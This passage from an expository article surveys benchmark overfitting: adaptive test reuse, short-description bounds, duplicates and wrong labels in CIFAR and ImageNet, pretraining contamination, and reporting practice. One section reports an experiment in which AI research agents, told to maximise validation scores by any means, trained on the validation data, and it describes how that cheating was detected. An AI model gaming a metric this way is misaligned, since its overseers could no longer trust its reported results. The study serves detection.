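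The largest gain came from cutting the thousand classes to two, so having many classes protects a test set less once researchers have good models. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes to begin with. More classes make it harder to combine information from many scores, but the formula for the best of k models doesn't include the number of classes. Reporting only the highest score therefore inflates it as much with ten classes as with a thousand, if the accuracy and the number of images are the same.

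### Attention only to new records

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a "leaderboard principle", the assumption that a researcher only cares whether a model beat the previous best. Such researchers act as if a Ladder were in place, even though they can see every score.

Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 models on 10,000 test images and reacts only to the twenty scores that set a record. The records could have fallen among the 1,000 rounds in about 10^40 ways. If the researcher had reacted to every score as good or bad, there would be about 10^301 possible histories. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to about 7 points in the first case and 19 in the second.

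Seven points is still far more than anyone has measured on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The principle is also an assumption about how researchers behave, and they often break it. They remove parts of a network to see how much accuracy it loses, look at the images it got wrong, and compare models on several criteria.

Researchers may also forget or ignore old results. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) represents a researcher's knowledge as a system that takes in each answer and produces the next question. When there are limits on how this system can change, the bounds fall between those for models chosen in advance and those for arbitrary adaptive research. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) find the idea that researchers have short memories interesting but ultimately untestable. They also find the assumption of independent mistakes on hard images difficult to verify,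 and doubt that a result about many classes on an artificial distribution reveals much about ImageNet.

### Short descriptions

Arora and Zhang's explanation starts from the fact that researchers have to describe a model well enough for others to reproduce it. They imagine a referee who has been asleep, like Rip van Winkle, since the test set was created. The referee knows all the mathematics and machine learning known at that time, but nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the smallest number of bits needed to tell this referee how to reproduce its result.

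A description of b bits is one of at most 2^b, and what the referee already knows cannot depend on the test images. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound therefore need to cover at most 2^b models, however many test scores the researchers looked at. With n test images, the error in the model's test score is at most of the order of √(b/n).

A network with millions of weights can have a short description because the referee doesn't need the weights. The referee trains the network again from a different random start, and the method has to work for most starts. A researcher who relied on a lucky seed would have to include the seed in the description, and a seed chosen from 10,000 adds about 13 bits. Techniques that were already well known in 2012 take only a few words to describe. Batch normalization, a later technique that rescales the values inside a network, takes about 100 bits because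 researchers may have adopted it for its good scores on ImageNet.

Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for two ImageNet networks. The errors in the table are top-5 errors, meaning that a prediction is wrong only if the correct label isn't among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Validation error | Description length, bits | Upper limit on population error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 | 7.39% to 9.49% |
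| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 | 8.08% to 10.35% |

The ranges depend on how many bits are counted for English text and whether the referee may know AlexNet. AlexNet's developers designed it using data from an earlier ImageNet competition and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began.

These limits are much tighter than those from worst-case theory for thousands of adaptive scores, but they are too wide to rank good models. They are wider still on a smaller test set such as CIFAR-10's, where a network with a 426-bit description and a test error of 5% could have a population error of up to about 13.5%.

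The method treats every bit as though researchers might have chosen it to suit the test images. Comparing ResNet-152 with the majority-vote attack shows how pessimistic that assumption is. To reproduce the vote, the referee would need 1,000 bits, one for each labelling, indicating whether to reverse it. The longer description of ResNet-152 has about as many bits, but most of them specify details such as layer sizes and learning rates, which researchers chose for many reasons besides their effect on the test images.

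### Research agents with 32-token prompts

No real referee can forget the last decade of research, but a software agent can start again without any memory of earlier scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test the short-description explanation with AI research agents based on the language model Claude Opus. The experiment had four steps:

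1. An "explorer" agent changes a training program, trains a model, looks at its validation score and tries again, up to several hundred times.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a second agent reads its notes and code and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols.
3. A fresh "reproducer" agent receives this prompt, the training data and some starter code, but no validation data, and trains a model.
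4. Bertran and colleagues compare the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

They used eight datasets. Five were for classification: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, incomes in census data, artificial gene data and the sentiment of film reviews. The other three were for training a language model, an image generator and a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. For each dataset, they kept a holdout set that no agent saw. The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight.

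With 32-token prompts, the reproducers matched the explorers at 38 of 41 records. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. A 64-token prompt gave the same total. For the language model, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices, yet a 16-token prompt preserved performance. Performance dropped sharply at eight tokens, too few to include details such as the batch size.

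The prompts carried useful information. On six datasets, Bertran and colleagues also gave reproducers an empty prompt, and those reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first model.

However, a reproducer counted as matching the explorer if its score was at most 5% worse in relative terms. If an explorer reaches 94% on CIFAR-10, a reproducer with 89.3% still passes. The test can therefore show that a short prompt conveys most of a strategy, but not whether the explorer's score is inflated by a few tenths of a point.

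The guarantee for the reproducer is loose too. If the prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, and there are n validation examples, then with probability 1 − δ the reproducer's validation accuracy is within

√( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

of its population accuracy. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 examples and a δ of 5%, this is about 20 points. The bound is so wide because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. It also doesn't cover the explorer's own model.

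### One bit of feedback per model

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues left out the prompts and, after each model, told the explorer only whether it had beaten the record. This single bit is less feedback than the Ladder of Blum and Hardt gives, which includes a rounded score for each new record. On all eight datasets, with three runs on each, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout set as explorers with full scores, or slightly better.

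This is the most direct evidence for the leaderboard principle. It shows that an agent can find equally good models without the extra information, though not that human researchers ignore everything except records. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agent often chooses between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough that a yes-or-no answer is sufficient.

One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues stopped each run after T = 50 models or seven records. The first model always sets a record, so by the j-th record there are at most C(T − 1, j − 1) possible histories, with C defined as for REUSE. If each record gets an equal share of a total error level δ, the validation accuracy at the j-th record is within

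√( ln(14 C(T − 1, j − 1) / δ) / (2n) )

of the population accuracy. With 5,000 examples and a δ of 5%, this is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 points for the seventh, which has about 14 million possible histories.

For classification, a sharper calculation that accounts for the model's accuracy gave half-widths between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. The intervals hold for all the records at once, so if two of them don't overlap, the later model is really better. This guarantee requires the limits on models and records, since Allouah and Duchi's attack often succeeded with record scores alone by submitting thousands of routers.

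### Overfitting on purpose

If short prompts preserve real improvements, they should fail to preserve improvements that exist only on the validation set. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise validation performance by any means and gave them direct access to the validation examples and labels. For several datasets, they also made overfitting easier by using fewer examples or adding wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200.

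The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts then tried to match the explorers.

| | Reproducer more than 5% worse | Reproducer within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted records | 38 | 0 |
| Other records | 6 | 58 |

The reproducers' failures thus identified all the overfitted records, with false alarms at 6 of the other 64, or 9%.

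The perfect detection rate was almost guaranteed, because the explorers gained their advantage by training on validation examples that the reproducers didn't have. The reproducers were also told to ignore any advice to use validation data. The experiment shows that the method detects this kind of cheating, but the overfitting that concerns users of a standard split is much smaller and comes from reacting to scores.

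Bertran and colleagues also point out that Claude Opus's training data may have included some of the validation data. They forbade pretrained networks on ImageNet for a similar reason. They think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because the explorers improved gradually and very short prompts failed. They still recommend repeating the experiment on datasets collected after the language model was trained.

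Unlike the sleeping referee, even an agent that has memorised no test images knows the designs and settings that people developed over many years of testing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a few tokens are enough to name them. Bertran and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 validation and holdout sets by dividing the standard test set in half, so earlier research had already used both halves. If that research inflated the scores of popular designs, it did so on both halves, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The experiment therefore measures only the overfitting that the agents added.

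### Rankings, scores and automated search

Pairing protects rankings but not scores, so researchers can tell which of two models is better after many comparisons even when neither score is accurate. Similarity protects both, because the difference between similar models' scores is less noisy, and picking the best of them inflates its score less. Many classes, attention to records and short descriptions limit how far a score can be from the population accuracy, but they protect a ranking only when the models' accuracies differ by more than the remaining error.

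Automated search could weaken several of these protections. An agent can keep every small improvement, including those too small for paired comparisons to confirm. Sun and colleagues' self-improving agents accepted many false improvements in this way when the rules were lax. An agent can also store every past score and examine every error, while a researcher has a short memory and attends only to record scores. And if an agent combines hundreds of models, with weights tuned on the test set, the result may no longer have a short description.

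On the other hand, an agent is easier to restrict than a research community, because the people who run it can hide the examples, return one bit per model and fix the number of models in advance. The results with one-bit feedback suggest that such restrictions need not reduce accuracy. Agents' designs may also be as similar to one another as those from ordinary research. This was true of the designs found by DARTS, but nobody has shown it for agents that can rewrite a whole training program.

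Moritz Hardt, a co-inventor of the Ladder, argues that people should read benchmarks mainly as rankings. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Models mostly kept their order on the replication test sets, and Hardt gives evidence that rankings can also hold across very different datasets. Popular models rank largely the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, although the images and classes are different. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracies, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets.

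This evidence concerns models trained on the same data, which is rarely true of language models. Hardt compares the problem to an exam for which some students have prepared more than others. A model may rank higher because its training data contained more material like the test. He suggests training all the models on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

Multi-task benchmarks have a further weakness, because their rankings depend on how they combine scores across tasks. Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular one can change how the best models rank, even if the best models' answers stay the same.

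## Duplicates and label errors in the standard splits

A researcher who keeps to the standard split, never tunes on the test set and scores one model once can still report too high a figure if some of the test photographs are also in the training set. A network can then recall a label instead of recognising what the picture shows. MNIST's makers had a record of who wrote each digit, and they avoided a related problem by keeping each writer's digits on one side of the split. Photographs from the web come with no such record. The same picture often appears on many websites in different sizes and colours, and a random division puts some of the copies on each side.

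Dataset makers often delete images that match pixel for pixel, but this leaves near-duplicates. Researchers usually shift, flip and recolour training images at random (data augmentation), which makes near-duplicates more useful to the network because one of the altered versions may look almost exactly like the copy in the test set.

### The search for duplicates in CIFAR

Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for such copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Comparing every test image with every training image by eye would have taken 500 million comparisons for each dataset, so they trained a small network on the training images and used the values in one of its last layers to describe each image. The network had learned to ignore small shifts and colour changes, so near-duplicates got similar descriptions. For each test image, they found the training image with the closest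 description.

One person then went through the pairs, starting with the closest, and sorted them into four categories. Exact duplicates had practically the same pixels. Near-duplicates came from the same camera shot but differed in colour, position or scale. "Very similar" pairs were separate pictures that looked the same at first glance, and all other pairs were "different". The reviewer stopped after twenty "different" pairs in a row.

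In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one elsewhere in the test set. In CIFAR-100, the numbers were 891 and 104. Barz and Denzler count both kinds in the 3.3% and 10% they report, but a network can benefit from memorizing only the copies in the training set, so the relevant shares are 2.9% and 8.9%. They suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower, and 500 different pictures of maple trees are harder to find than 5,000 of birds. The cockroach class had the most, with 33 duplicates among its 100 test images.

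These counts depend on the search method. Recht and colleagues mentioned in passing that 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images were duplicates. *Watertight Data Splits*, a 2025 poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a new search that found almost 200 duplicates in CIFAR-10 beyond the original 286, an increase of 68%. For CIFAR-100, the increase was only 4%.

Networks memorize training images that are duplicated in the test set. A ResNet-110 mislabelled 5.3% of the whole CIFAR-10 test set but none of the images with a copy in the training set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 26.1% overall and 2.9% on the duplicated images.

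### Error rates on ciFAIR

Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates in the test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images, the collection behind both datasets, and called the result ciFAIR, for "fair CIFAR". They accepted a new picture only if it didn't duplicate any of its three nearest neighbours. They left the training sets unchanged so people could test existing networks on ciFAIR without retraining them. But they couldn't find trained versions of the six networks they wanted to compare, so they trained them themselves. The table shows the error rates in per cent.

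| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

The abstract of the journal version of *Do We Train on Test Data?* mentions a drop in accuracy of "between 9% and 14%", but these figures are relative increases in the error rate. For example, PyramidNet's error rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 17.05% to 19.38%, a relative increase of 13.7%, while its accuracy fell by 2.33 percentage points. The average increase in error rate was 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The smallest relative increase was 7.7%, for DenseNet on CIFAR-10.

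Duplicates can't explain all of the increase in error. If a network gets every duplicate right, all its errors fall on the other 96.75% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Replacing the duplicates with images as hard as the others then multiplies the error rate by 1/0.9675, an increase of 3.4%. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 11%. All twelve measured increases are above these limits, so the replacement images must be harder than the average test image.

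ResNet-110 misclassified about 5.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images that had no copy in the training set, and its total error on ciFAIR-10 implies an error rate of about 16% on the 325 replacements. A ResNet-110 had a similar error rate, 14.8%, on CIFAR-10.1, whose images also come from the unused part of Tiny Images. Duplication therefore accounts for only about 0.15 of the 0.51 points that ResNet-110 lost when the CIFAR-10 duplicates were replaced, and for about 2.3 of the 3.2 points on CIFAR-100. The replacements may have been harder because rejecting candidates that resembled existing images removed some of the more typical and easier ones.

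The ranking on CIFAR-100 did not change. On CIFAR-10, only Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapped places, and their scores on the original test set had differed by a single image. Barz and Denzler took this as good news but cautioned that all six networks are large enough to memorise the whole training set. A smaller network that recognises new images just as well, but can't memorise the duplicates, would have scored lower on the original test set, and its developers might never have published it.

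### Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet

Geier (2019), in *Training on test data*, used much the same procedure on Fashion-MNIST and removed 5.98% of its test images without replacing them. Four simple classifiers, none of them a deep network, lost between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. These figures imply that one of them, a random forest, was right on about 91% of the removed images and 84% of the others.

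Memorisation may not explain the loss of accuracy. Geier treated two garments as very similar even if they differed in a feature such as a zip or a pattern, so many of the pairs probably show different products of the same common design. A plain T-shirt is easy to classify whether or not the training set contains one just like it. A linear classifier lost the most accuracy, and it has far too few parameters to memorise 60,000 images.

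Duplicates lower scores on ImageNet. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found 797 validation images that each had a pixel-identical copy in the training set with a different label. A network that has memorized the training label therefore misclassifies the validation image. When Kisel and colleagues removed these images, EfficientNetV2's accuracy rose from 85.56% to 86.51%.

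They also found 269 validation images with near-duplicates among the training images, such as two views of the same dam. Most of these pairs had matching labels. Removing the 269 images barely changed EfficientNetV2's accuracy, from 85.56% to 85.59%. Their removal could have little effect because they make up only 0.5% of the validation set. Even if the network had classified all of them correctly, removing them would have lowered its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

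In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) used an automatic search to find ImageNet validation images with identical or near-identical copies in the training set, then grouped them by whether the copy had the same label. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 96% of the 812 images whose copy had the same label and 31% of the 868 whose copy had a different one, compared with 80.4% of the whole validation set.

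### Why the effect differs between datasets

Write d for the share of test images that have a copy in the training set. The change that these images make to a network's score is

effect of duplicates = d × (accuracy on the copied images − accuracy on the rest)

The table applies this to the networks above.

| Test images | Share with a copy | Accuracy on copied images | Accuracy on the rest | Effect on the score, points |
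|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 2.9% | 100% | 94.6% | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 8.9% | 97.1% | 71.7% | +2.3 |
| ImageNet, same label, ResNet-50 | 1.6% | 96.1% | 81.0% | +0.2 |
| ImageNet, different label, ResNet-50 | 1.7% | 31.0% | 81.0% | −0.9 |

CIFAR-100 has three times as many duplicates as CIFAR-10, but their effect on accuracy is about fifteen times as large, because the network is much less accurate on the rest of the CIFAR-100 test set and so gains more from memorizing them. As networks improve, this gain shrinks in percentage points, but the differences between competing networks shrink too, so the gain doesn't necessarily matter less.

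The formula gives the effect of copied images on the score but not its cause. The model may have memorized these images, but they may also be easier than others, as with the plain T-shirts. To find out how much of the effect comes from memorization, researchers have to change the training data and measure how the score changes.

### Controlled experiments with duplicates

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, measured duplicates for a task that has far more of them than CIFAR. Some researchers identify malicious programs by converting each byte of a program into a pixel and training a network to predict from the resulting image, for example, which malware family the program belongs to. Programs in a family share much of their code, so their images can be nearly identical. In the published split of one dataset,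 MaleVis, 50.6% of the test images have an exact or near duplicate in the training set.

Larson and Leach compared an ordinary random split with one that kept only a single image from each group of near-duplicates. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven datasets they tested. But removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which might itself lower accuracy. MaleVis, for example, lost 58% of its images.

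Larson and Leach trained a control network on a random training set of the same size as the deduplicated one and scored both networks on the clean test set. They point out that this control doesn't separate the two effects, because a random training set contains fewer distinct images than a deduplicated one of equal size and may still include copies of the test images.

They therefore designed a stricter comparison, in which they fixed the clean test set and removed every training image that had a near-duplicate in the test set. They drew pairs of equally large training sets from the remaining pool, one with only distinct images and one with duplicates left in. They also trained on the whole remaining pool, which had 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images as the set of distinct ones. If the smaller training set had caused the drop, adding the extra copies should have brought the accuracy back up.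 The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Dataset | Random split | Clean test set, distinct training images | Clean test set, whole remaining pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaleVis | 96.4 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.3 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| MOTIF | 63.4 | 52.4 | 52.2 |
| AndroDex | 96.3 | 92.6 | 93.9 |

The extra copies made almost no difference to accuracy. When training sets were the same size, training with duplicates was never significantly better, and on MaleVis it was 4.7 points worse at full size, presumably because the set contained fewer distinct images. The drop must therefore have another cause, most likely that the test images no longer have copies in the training set. Deduplication also changed the mix of classes in the test sets, but accuracy measures that weight classes equally fell on the same five datasets.

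The other two datasets, Malimg and Dumpware10, showed no significant drop. About a third of Malimg's test images have a near-duplicate in the training set under a random split, but the network was right 99.1% of the time even without copies, so by the formula they could add at most 0.3 points. This seems to explain the Malimg result better than Larson and Leach's suggestion that there was little or no leakage.

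This work also shows that checking for identical files isn't enough. MalNet-Tiny excludes repeated program files, but two different files can produce the same picture, and 14.9% of the test images are pixel-identical to a training image. In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of product recognition, splitting shop photographs by filename left 60.5% of the test images with an identical copy in the training set. A network was right on 43.8% of these and 28.7% of the others, so by the formula the copies added about nine points to its accuracy. Grouping similar pictures before the split reduced the known near-duplicates to at most 0.9% of the test images.

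Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, studied programs that learn from human ratings to score how well a caption describes a picture. One of these programs, Pearl, was trained on a collection that contains 68% of the ratings in another collection's test set. When they removed these duplicates from the training data, the agreement between Pearl's scores and people's fell from 61.3 to 57.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. It fell by 6.4 points on the duplicated examples and by only 1.2 on examples with new pictures. As a control, they instead removed the same number of similar examples that were not duplicates, and Pearl kept its whole advantage on the duplicated ones.

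The advantage also grew with each pass through the training data, from 2.5 points after the first to 10.4 later, as expected from memorisation. But for a second program, DENEB, the advantage stayed below one point. Pearl's training set contained each duplicated caption 6.4 times on average, and DENEB's only once. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same simple learners on both collections, the larger networks generally gained more from duplicates than a linear model did. Counting duplicates is therefore not enough to tell how much they raised a particular score.

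### Test data in pretraining

Even a clean split only separates the training and test images of one dataset. Many networks are now pretrained on a huge collection of web images or text before being adapted to a task. If that collection contains test examples, the contamination can affect image networks as well as language models.

Ramos and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for images from five benchmarks. They found copies of 10.7% of the test images they checked from OpenImages, 9.6% from TextCaps, 4.6% from ImageNet, 4.6% from COCO and 1.8% from Flickr30k. The true shares may be higher, because they used a strict threshold and in a trial detected only 16% of the images they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered.

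They then tested OpenCLIP, a network trained on LAION to match pictures with captions, but not trained on ImageNet's labels. It correctly classified 67.7% of the 2,281 copied ImageNet validation images, compared with 53.5% of the rest and 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. By the formula, the copies raised its overall score by about 0.6 points. Some of this increase may not come from memorization, since pictures that many websites reuse could be clearer than others. Testing a similar network not trained on LAION on the same 2,281 images would help show how much does.

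Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to check it for every test question, and searching for exact wording misses paraphrases. *Soft contamination*, a study of the training text of the language model Olmo 3, found items equivalent in meaning to 76% of the test problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two sets of programming tasks. In controlled experiments, training on such equivalents raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points.

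Researchers can avoid the search by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing a model's scores on the old and new sets. GSM1k, for example, is a commissioned set of 1,000 school arithmetic problems that matches the public set GSM8K in human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of answers. As with new image test sets, a lower score on the new problems may only mean that they are harder. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that the model may have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its answers.

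*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* tested 47 public models and several deliberately contaminated ones on three versions of questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K: the originals, paraphrases, and newly generated equivalents. The public models' ranking on the original questions correlated at 0.997 with their ranking on the paraphrases and at 0.972 with their ranking on the new questions. No public model moved more than three places between the originals and the paraphrases. A model deliberately trained on the GSM8K test questions fell by up to 17 places, so the method can detect a serious advantage from contamination.

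Tests on the deliberately contaminated models also showed that paraphrases are less reliable than new questions for detecting contamination. Models trained on the paraphrases scored no higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases, so they appeared clean, but they scored much lower on the new questions. On the HellaSwag benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, because rewording had made the questions harder. Without clean models for comparison, researchers would have mistaken this drop for contamination.

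The 47 models are from the time of Llama 3 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Nearly all the models in *VeRA* did slightly better on fresh versions of GSM8K, but that benchmark is easy for all of them, which leaves little room for an advantage. The most extreme case in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* is ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which wrote out 80% of the GSM8K test questions with their answers and 96% of the HumanEval programming problems with their reference solutions.

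Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over twenty benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This penalty is severe because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, so its real ability probably lies between the two averages. Still, contamination that differs this much between models can change their ranking.

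### Wrong labels

Label errors also remain in a test set that is never changed. Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to check four related classes in the ImageNet validation set. The label was correct for 68% of the images labelled mink, 44% of those labelled weasel, 32% of those labelled polecat and 2% (one image) of those labelled black-footed ferret. Of the images labelled black-footed ferret, 80% showed domestic ferrets. These animals are unusually hard to tell apart, so the figures don't represent ImageNet as a whole.

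The people who labelled the training images often made the same errors, so these are not random noise. A network that learns to label domestic ferrets "black-footed ferrets" scores better on the validation set than one that distinguishes the two. When networks get nearly all answers right, this can decide their ranking. Suppose 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong. Network A is right on 96% of the correctly labelled images and reproduces half of the wrong labels, so it scores 0.97 × 96% + 0.03 × 50% ≈ 94.6%. Network B is right on 97% of the correctly labelled images and reproduces none of the wrong labels, so it scores only 94.1% despite being the better network. A perfect network would score 97%, so any higher score would require reproducing wrong labels.

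Sometimes the same class label covers different objects in the training and validation sets. ImageNet's training images for "canoe" mainly show canoes, but its validation images all show kayaks. OpenCLIP, which classifies pictures by comparing them with class names, got 48% of these validation images right when Kisel and colleagues used the name "canoe" and 100% when they used "kayak", so the errors came from the class name.

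### Correcting a test set or keeping it comparable

Correcting the labels is hard. At least two earlier studies had reviewed 57% of the ImageNet validation images, but they agreed on a label for only 33% of the full set. Some classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", overlap. Kisel and colleagues also estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes, so no single label is clearly right for them.

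Every correction also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, and how much harder depends on the change. If researchers only delete duplicates or correct labels, they can rescore any model whose predictions they still have. They need the trained model if they add images, and they may have to retrain it if they redefine the classes. For many older papers, only the published score is still available, without the predictions or the trained model.

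ciFAIR is a compromise. Because the training sets are the same as CIFAR's, any network trained on CIFAR can take the new test. The ciFAIR web page lists each network's error rates on both the original and the corrected test sets, so readers can compare it with older work and also see what it loses without the duplicates. But the replacement images turned out to be harder, so the difference between the two columns overstates the effect of the duplicates. The page also provides lists of the duplicates, and researchers could use these to drop the affected images instead. That would leave 9,675 test images in CIFAR-10 and hardly change the standard error.

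New corrections can also leave several versions in use at once. The Los Alamos poster announces a further cleaned version called ciFAIRer, and Kisel and colleagues expect that ImageNet may end up with several sets of labels and scoring rules. They still consider better validation labels clearly worthwhile. The original CIFAR test sets remain adequate for ranking networks whose scores are well apart, since removing the duplicates changed the order only of networks whose scores had differed by a single image. If the best models make about as many errors as a test set has wrong labels, the old scores on it are still comparable but no longer show which model is better.

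## How to report results on a fixed split

Dataset owners can correct labels or publish a new test set, but a researcher with a finished network usually has to report a score on the test set everyone else uses. That score is most useful if the test images played no part in choosing the network and the paper gives enough detail for readers to check this.

### From the training images to one test score

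For CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put the 10,000 published test images aside and leave them as they are.
2. Draw 5,000 of the 50,000 training images at random, 500 from each class, as a validation set, and save the list.
3. Decide how many configurations to try for each method, how many seeds to use at the end, and whether to retrain the chosen configuration on all 50,000 images.
4. Train the candidates on the other 45,000 images, and use only their validation scores to choose the design, the hyperparameters and the number of passes through the data.
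5. Train the final networks according to the plan.
6. Score them all on the test images in one session and report every score.

*Deep Learning Models*, a collection of example programs, shows how to reserve the first 1,000 MNIST training digits for validation. This is rather few, because the standard error on 1,000 digits for a network with 99% accuracy is 0.3 percentage points, which is more than the difference in accuracy between many MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 images give the same standard error at 95% accuracy.

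The programs also avoid a common mistake. If a program randomly alters the training images and takes the validation images from the same collection, it alters those too, and the validation score no longer measures performance on unaltered images. The programs therefore load the training images twice, once with the random changes and once without, and take the validation images from the unaltered copy.

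Retraining on all 50,000 images usually helps a little and gives the network the same amount of training data as most published CIFAR-10 networks. But it leaves no validation images for picking a checkpoint, so the researcher has to set the length of training from the earlier runs. The researcher also has to decide before testing whether to use the retrained network, because scoring both networks and keeping the better one means choosing a model by its test score.

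Most papers use ImageNet's public validation images as a test set. To avoid tuning on those images, a researcher should set aside some of the 1.28 million training images for validation and state clearly which set is which.

Researchers sometimes discover a programming error only when the test score is absurdly low. They then have to fix the error and evaluate the network on the test set again, and should mention both in the paper.

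### What to report

| Detail | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, exact split and any images left out | A favourable home-made split, or scores on different images |
| Number of configurations and seeds tried, including abandoned ones | Selection of the best of many scores |
| Data used to choose hyperparameters and checkpoint | Test-tuning |
| Validation score next to each test score | Test-tuning that the authors overlooked |
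| Configurations tried for each baseline, and their source | An unfair comparison |
| Pretraining data and any search for duplicates | Memorised test images |

Even when the tuning is honest, a search over 200 configurations tends to find a better network than a search over five, so a new method can beat an older one just because its developers tried more configurations. The simplest safeguard is to give every method the same number of configurations. Readers also need to know when a baseline's settings come from an earlier paper, since such settings disadvantaged some of the baselines compared with MCRec.

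The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, includes reporting the validation score for each test result. Choosing the model with the best validation score tends to inflate that score slightly, so we would expect the model's test score to be a little lower. A test score well above the validation score can have legitimate causes, such as retraining on more data or an easier test set. Without such a cause, the gap suggests that the test data influenced the choice of model.

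### Two kinds of error bar

Suppose five networks that differ only in their seed score 95.41%, 95.08%, 95.33%, 95.19% and 95.29% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Their average is 95.26%. Write aᵢ for the individual scores, ā for their average and K for the number of seeds. The spread over seeds is the standard deviation

s = √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (K − 1) ) ≈ 0.13 points

and dividing it by √K gives the standard error of the average over seeds, 0.06 points. The sampling error of the test set comes from the formula for a single score:

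√( 0.9526 × 0.0474 / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.21 points

The 0.06 points describe how far the average would typically move if someone trained five more networks and scored them on the same images. The 0.21 points describe how far a score would typically move with other test images. Training fifty networks would shrink the first figure to about 0.02 points and leave most of the second. (The formula slightly overstates the sampling error of an average, because some of each network's luck cancels out.)

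A paper that reports "95.26 ± 0.06" without explanation looks more than three times as precise as it is. Authors should say whether the number after the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether it measures variation across seeds or across test images. Neither kind of variation includes the effect of a different training set, which only redrawn splits can show.

### McNemar's test

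To compare two networks on the same images, we need to know which images each one got right. Suppose the first of the five networks above and the first baseline network give these results:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New network right | 9,388 | 153 |
| New network wrong | 110 | 349 |

McNemar's test uses only the 263 images that exactly one network gets right. Write b for the number that only the new network gets right and c for the number that only the baseline gets right. Measured in standard deviations, the new network's lead on these images is

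z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 43 / √263 ≈ 2.65

If the networks are equally good, the probability of a value at least this far from zero in either direction is about 0.8%. Comparing the two accuracies, 95.41% and 94.98%, as if they came from separate test sets would have given a z of 1.4 and a probability of about 16%. Publishing each network's predictions lets others run the more sensitive test later without retraining the networks.

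When the networks disagree on only a few images, the bell curve is a poor approximation, and treating each disagreement as a fair coin flip and calculating the probability exactly is better. If one network wins nine of ten disagreements, the chance of a result at least this lopsided is 2 × (10 + 1)/2¹⁰ ≈ 2.1%, while the formula for z gives 1.1%. Researchers who test several baselines also need a correction such as Bonferroni's.

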